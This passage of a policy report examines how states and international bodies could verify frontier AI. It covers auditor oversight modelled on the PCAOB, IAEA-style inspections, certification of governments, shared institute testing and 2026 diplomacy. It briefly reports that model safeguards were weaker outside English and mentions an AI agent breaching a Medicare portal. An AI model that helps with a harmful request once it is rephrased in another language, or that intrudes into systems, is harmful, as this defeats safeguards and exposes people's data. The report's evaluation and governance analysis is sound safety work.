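A state that can't check its certifiers should be slow to protect them or their clients from lawsuits, because lawsuits can expose a bad certificate that the state missed. Because PIP had gone bankrupt, many of its customers sued TÜV instead, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found that the certifier had been negligent. Legal protection for certifiers could have prevented that finding. There are still good arguments for some protection. Under an optional scheme like SB 813, a developer has little reason to pay for verification unless it gets something in return. A small non-profit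 certifier also couldn't survive a lawsuit over a catastrophe, so it might refuse the most dangerous work without a limit on its liability.

### A public auditor of auditors

The best-developed model for checking private auditors is the American system for overseeing audits of company accounts. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron scandal, because accountants had mostly been policing one another. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, appoints the board's five members and approves its budget. Fees on listed companies and brokers fund that budget, which was about $400 million in 2025.

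Audit firms must register with the PCAOB before they can audit a listed company. The board sets standards for their work and inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and most others at least every three years. Its inspectors choose some audits because they look risky and others at random. They read the auditors' working papers on the hardest parts and check whether the evidence supports the conclusion, but they don't repeat the whole audit. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

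These inspections found that auditors had too little evidence for their opinion in 46% of the inspected audits in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Too little evidence doesn't necessarily mean that a company's accounts were wrong, and the figures aren't representative of all audits because the board prefers to inspect risky ones. Still, frontier AI auditing lacks the settled rules and professional exams that accounting has had for generations, so it would be surprising if its error rate were lower.

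Inspection also makes a false pass riskier for the auditor. In the earlier illustration, an auditor with three clients gains from cheating unless the chance of discovery is above about 27%. If a board re-examined one audit in three and recognised every false pass, the chance would be 33%. If its inspectors recognised only half of the false passes, the chance would fall to 17%, and the auditor would again gain from cheating. A board that lacks expertise may therefore fail to deter cheating even if it inspects many audits.

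The PCAOB has its own weaknesses. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly for using confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, which former PCAOB staff had helped it obtain. An AI board would have the same trouble keeping its plans secret, because specialists are few and often change jobs. Independence from politicians isn't guaranteed either. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and move its work to the regulator above it, though the proposal failed in the Senate.

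Accreditation bodies do a related job, checking certifiers before they start work and periodically afterward. An AI scheme needs this too, so that a state can find out that an auditor can't test for biological weapons before the auditor produces a bad audit. But accreditors judge competence against written standards, which don't yet exist for many frontier AI tests. Until they do, a state will probably learn more about its auditors by inspecting their finished audits than by checking their qualifications.

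### The least capacity a delegated scheme needs

A state can delegate nearly all the testing, but it should keep the ability to:

- **write a requirement that a developer can fail**, which Illinois has largely left to the developers;
- **get the raw evidence** from both the developer and the auditor, sometimes without notice, as TÜV could have done at PIP;
- **repeat part of the work**, or hire someone unconnected with the original auditor to do it;
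- **take back a task** when a system is new or has changed, as the FAA should have done with MCAS;
- **stop a dangerous product and remove a bad certifier**, which requires at least one other certifier able to take over.

The amount of repeated testing can be small. If five developers each undergo a yearly audit of 100 person-weeks and the state repeats a fifth of each, the repeated work takes 100 person-weeks, or about two people working full time. But two people can't be experts in biology, hacking, model training, physical security and company management. With two or three specialists in each field, plus a few lawyers and investigators, a realistic minimum is perhaps 15 to 20 people. That minimum would be higher if the state licensed IVOs with very different methods, since its staff would have to understand all those methods.

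Even at $1 million a person, a team of 15 to 20 specialists would cost $15 million to $20 million a year, well below what Britain spends on its AI Security Institute. Illinois already makes large developers share the cost of administering its Act, and split among five developers, the team would cost each of them $3 million to $4 million a year. Recruiting the specialists would be harder than paying them. A state that could hire only five or six could cover one or two dangers properly and require audits for the rest, as long as it didn't present those audits as its own certificate of safety.

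## Could an international body verify frontier AI across borders?

No international body could yet inspect frontier developers well enough to catch one determined to cheat, and neither the United States nor China has agreed to allow such inspections. It would be easier to check whether each government properly supervises its own developers. National testing institutes have also shared tests since 2024, which requires no new body, but shared tests are unlikely to expose a company that is hiding something.

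### Inspecting developers: the nuclear model

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that some observers have asked whether AI will need international inspections of large data centres, partly like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards, which are checks that they don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

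A nuclear plant declares how much plutonium or enriched uranium it holds, and inspectors check the amount by weighing the material, measuring its radiation and taking samples. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If inspectors find only 108 kg, the missing 2 kg is a quarter of the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

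The IAEA has about 280 inspectors, who make some 3,000 visits a year to more than 1,300 sites. Its regular annual budget for safeguards is roughly €160 million, about twice what Britain spends on its AI Security Institute. The IAEA's budget works out to around €120,000 a site, well below the price of even a basic frontier AI audit. Many of the sites hold little nuclear material, and the inspectors mostly measure one thing.

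Counting has limits even for plutonium. A large reprocessing plant can handle 8 tonnes of it a year, so a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Before 1991 Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at a site the IAEA was inspecting. Inspectors missed it because they looked mainly at the material Iraq had declared. More than 140 states have since accepted an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit more places and see more records. But the agency cannot impose penalties itself. When North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, the IAEA could only report it to the UN Security Council, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

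AI models are much harder to count than plutonium. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive the size of a phone. A thief can copy the model without removing anything from the developer's stock. An inspector who found the drive would still have to test the model to learn whether it was dangerous.

Computer chips would be better to count. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in Illinois and South Korea, then takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips working for 100 days. Those chips might draw 40 megawatts, which is difficult to hide. But inspectors can't tell from the power supply whether the chips are training a model or serving ordinary customers. The threshold would also become outdated. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given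 ability by two-thirds each year, after two years about 3,200 chips could do what took 29,000.

The nuclear treaty also makes exceptions for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI. Both are among the five nuclear-armed states it recognises, and these states choose which civilian sites to open to the IAEA. An AI inspectorate with the same exception would miss nearly every frontier developer.

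### What a treaty would need

A national auditor can usually count on the state for help if a company lies. Under a treaty, the state itself may cheat. It could lend a developer a secret data centre, forge electricity records or threaten employees who talk to inspectors. Inspectors would therefore need evidence that neither the company nor its government could fake. AAL-4, the highest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose, is meant to provide this, but they judge that it isn't yet feasible.

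The inspectors would have to establish that a country's declarations were correct and complete. Random checks can help with correctness. If a developer has faked the records for 1% of its declared chips, inspectors who examine 300 of them at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one fake, provided they can recognise it. But they can't sample chips the country never declared. To find those, they would need sales records from chip factories, satellite images, electricity data and informants.

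Several technical methods could make the inspectors' work easier:

- **Location checks.** A chip answers a coded signal from a computer whose position inspectors know. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 km away. The reply doesn't reveal what the chip is computing.
- **Tamper-evident logs.** The chip records its own activity and signs the record with a secret key. Inspectors then have to trust whoever designed the chip, and China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over suspected back doors in chips sold there. Nvidia denied that there were any.
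- **Replaying part of the training.** The developer keeps copies of the model from different stages of training. Inspectors rerun randomly chosen stretches and see whether the declared data turn one copy into the next. Small numerical differences between machines complicate the comparison, and inspectors need a secure computer that both sides trust.
- **Cryptographic proofs.** A developer proves a statement about its training without revealing the data or the model. For a frontier training run, the extra computation would be far too expensive today.

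Researchers have tried versions of these methods on a small scale, but none is ready for use at a frontier data centre whose owner is trying to defeat it. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to fund the missing research, and leading companies to pilot the methods before a treaty depends on them.

Inspectors also have to detect a violation in time. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of plutonium within about a month if the plutonium is in a form that a state could quickly use in a weapon. A yearly inspection of AI developers might not find a 100-day training run until well after it had finished, when the model might already be in several countries. For now, a treaty could more credibly cover the location and size of large data centres than what happens inside them.

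### Certifying governments instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions (countries or other territories with their own laws) rather than companies or AI projects. Its assessors would check whether a government's rules met an international minimum and whether the government enforced them. National regulators would continue to examine the developers.

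Trade restrictions would give countries a reason to seek certification. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a few major countries could start the organisation. Members would ban imports of goods that integrate AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to them. Certification could require a country to apply these bans, so each country that joined would make it more expensive for the others to stay out.

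The proposal borrows from the international bodies for civil aviation (ICAO), shipping (IMO) and money laundering (the Financial Action Task Force). All three monitor governments. In 2015, for example, ICAO publicly flagged serious problems in how Thailand's regulator certified airlines. Japan and South Korea restricted new Thai flights, and the United States later downgraded the country's safety rating. Thailand set up a new regulator, hired experts from the British aviation authority's consulting arm and re-examined its airlines. ICAO lifted its warning in October 2017, but the American rating didn't recover until 2025.

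Thailand could afford to hire help. A poorer state that wants to meet an AI standard might fail because it lacks staff, and trade restrictions would then punish it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* recommends helping countries to implement the standards, partly because future rules may deny powerful AI to jurisdictions that govern it badly. The duties could also depend on what a country hosts. A country with no frontier developer and no large data centre might need only a few officials to control imports and report incidents. Requiring it to have a laboratory for white-box tests would make little sense.

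Trade pressure would be much less effective against the United States. If it refused certification, members would have to give up many of the best models and the goods that companies make with them. A ban on those goods would also be hard to define and enforce. If an engineer in Detroit uses an uncertified model to write part of a car's software, customs officers in Rotterdam can't tell by inspecting the car. A narrower ban on selling access to the models would be easier to enforce.

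A certified government can still approve a dangerous product. The Federal Aviation Administration was among the most respected regulators in the world when other countries relied on its approval of the 737 MAX. An international AI organisation would therefore need to review a sample of the national regulator's cases, including the evidence, as well as its laws and organisation charts.

### Tests that national institutes share

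An international network of AI institutes began work in November 2024 with members from Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

In the network's first joint exercise, institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on several languages and on whether it invented facts when summarising a text. They found that small differences in how a test was set up could change the results. Two institutes might therefore report different scores for the same model even if neither made an obvious mistake.

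In the second exercise, led by Singapore and Japan, the institutes put harmful requests to two models in ten languages. The safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. This matters to countries that rely on tests done in English, because a model that refuses a request in English may help with it in another language. The institutes also compared human judgements of the answers with an AI model's and found enough disagreement to recommend that people keep checking.

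In a third exercise in 2025, institutes tested whether agents leaked sensitive information or assisted with fraud, and how well they could hack. The testers learned that they had to read the record of an agent's steps as well as its final result, because an agent can fail a task for reasons unrelated to safety. Reading those records takes much longer than marking answers to a set of questions.

In all three exercises, the members were mainly testing methods. The first two used models with downloadable weights, so they provide no evidence that the members could jointly examine a model that a developer keeps private. An institute with access to an unreleased model would probably need the developer's permission to share what it found.

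In November 2026, a group of governments and companies promised to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols and results (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). A small institute could then repeat a test that it couldn't have designed. The institutes would still have to keep their best test questions out of the repository.

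### Choices for states with no frontier developer

Most countries use frontier AI without hosting a company that builds it, and their cheapest policy is to accept someone else's certificate. Accreditation bodies already do this for many products through two networks, IAF and ILAC, whose members recognise one another's approvals of certifiers and laboratories. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that governments could extend these networks to AI, which would spare companies repeated checks and ease their access to foreign markets. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which sets out criteria for rating national systems, counts membership of one of these arrangements as one measure of a state's capacity for cross-border enforcement.

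Membership is a weak measure for frontier AI, though. It means that a country's accreditor follows the network's procedures for the subjects covered, not that any of its approved certifiers can test whether a model would help someone make biological weapons. Two countries could recognise each other's certificates even if their certifiers can't do this work.

The 737 MAX case suggests a cautious way to rely on foreign certificates. After the second crash, many regulators grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and the European regulator did its own review before allowing it to fly again. A state can likewise accept a foreign certificate for an AI system in normal times, but keep the right to ask for the evidence and enough experts to understand it in case something goes wrong.

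Several states could share those experts. If ten countries shared a minimal supervisory team of 15 to 20 people, each would pay $1.5 million to $2 million a year and contribute about two specialists. The specialists would learn more together than they could in pairs at home. The countries would have to agree in advance on who could see the team's confidential findings, because a developer might refuse access if it distrusted even one of the governments.

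A large enough market can demand access. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, told Jefferson Public Radio that mid-sized countries could pool their economic influence with California's to persuade the biggest developers to follow safety guidelines. California would help such a coalition because its authorities can directly reach the many developers with offices and staff there. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology doubted that an international framework for commercial AI could come before an American one.

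He may be right about a worldwide framework, but a coalition could set conditions for selling in its own market. Those conditions should apply to the whole company, including models it uses only internally. For example, the coalition could require an audit of those models before a company sells anything to its members' governments. Starting with government purchases would limit the harm to local businesses if a developer refused the conditions.

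### The diplomacy of 2026

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the United Nations. Its signatories want developers to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. According to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*, they also want countries in every region to have scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They asked UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

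The Call began with 22 leaders, and the Finnish foreign ministry later counted support from nearly 30 countries. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it isn't binding and doesn't specify the capability thresholds. The United States and China didn't sign. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call, but his support doesn't give the UN authority to inspect developers in the United States or China.

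The Paris Declaration of 9 November has fewer government signatories, but it includes some of the companies whose systems would need inspection. Nine governments signed, including Britain, France and Japan, along with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google, Meta or xAI. The developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, even during training and internal use. They made a much looser promise on independent evaluation, which they will support "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company could reasonably claim that it already complies.

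In late September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) and other news reports. The American and Chinese texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the American text uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". Neither quoted text mentions inspections.

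Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. On 20 November, after returning, President Trump announced that he and President Xi Jinping would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or how the two countries would apply them. Bessent later said the presidents had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither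 side has explained how the agreement would work.

The incident channel is the most practical result so far, though it first needs better domestic reporting. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo says that both governments would need to make major AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. He thinks an agent that breaks into websites in either country is a likely trigger. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 12 weeks after it happened. If the portal had been Chinese, a hotline between Washington and Beijing would have gone unused for those 12 weeks, unless China had noticed the intrusion itself and wondered whether it was an attack.

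Exchanging test methods could also be a step toward verification, because the two governments can't check compliance with a limit on dangerous capabilities until they agree on how to measure those capabilities. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". By the end of November, the two governments had published nothing that contradicts him.

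### Secrecy, sovereignty and speed

Governments have good reason to fear that inspectors will spy. American officials acknowledged in 1999 that their intelligence services had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to gather information. A foreign inspector at a frontier developer might learn training methods worth billions of dollars, or find weaknesses that would help someone steal the model's weights.

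Other treaties limit this risk without abandoning inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors into private chemical plants, including American and Chinese ones. It also provides for challenge inspections at short notice, though no state has yet requested one. During these, the host may cover sensitive equipment and log off computers but has to try to answer the inspectors' questions another way. This works less well when inspectors need to examine the secret itself, which might be a new training method. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could analyse material too sensitive to share and report only its conclusion. Both governments would then have to trust that system and whoever built and checked it.

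The sovereignty objection is that no government should let foreigners decide how it regulates a technology so important to its economy and defence. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Even governments that favour international rules usually exempt their armed forces. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that these exemptions recur across the countries it covers, and that the separate rules for defence are often unpublished. An outside certifier couldn't tell whether a country had secret defence rules or none. Trager and colleagues leave military and intelligence systems out of their scheme, which makes it easier to accept but lets a government avoid scrutiny by moving a project to its defence ministry.

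States have accepted intrusive inspections when they wanted the same rights over a rival. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors beside an American one, to check what left the gates. The two governments did this without an international body. A similar arrangement may also be more realistic for the United States and China, since each would give up some secrecy in return for information about the other. Inspectors would find AI models harder to track than missiles, because a model can be carried out on a portable drive.

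Treaties also take a long time. Negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992 after more than a decade of talks, and it took effect in 1997. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so any test written into a treaty would be obsolete before the treaty took effect. Civil aviation avoids part of this problem because ICAO's council can adopt new technical standards without a new treaty. An AI treaty could likewise define the inspectors' rights and leave out the tests.

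Governments can start the slowest preparatory work before there is a treaty. They can require incident reports at home, build a register of advanced chips and pay for trials of inspection methods in data centres that their own companies run. If relations between the United States and China suddenly improved, the two sides could negotiate over equipment that inspectors had already tested by trying to cheat it.
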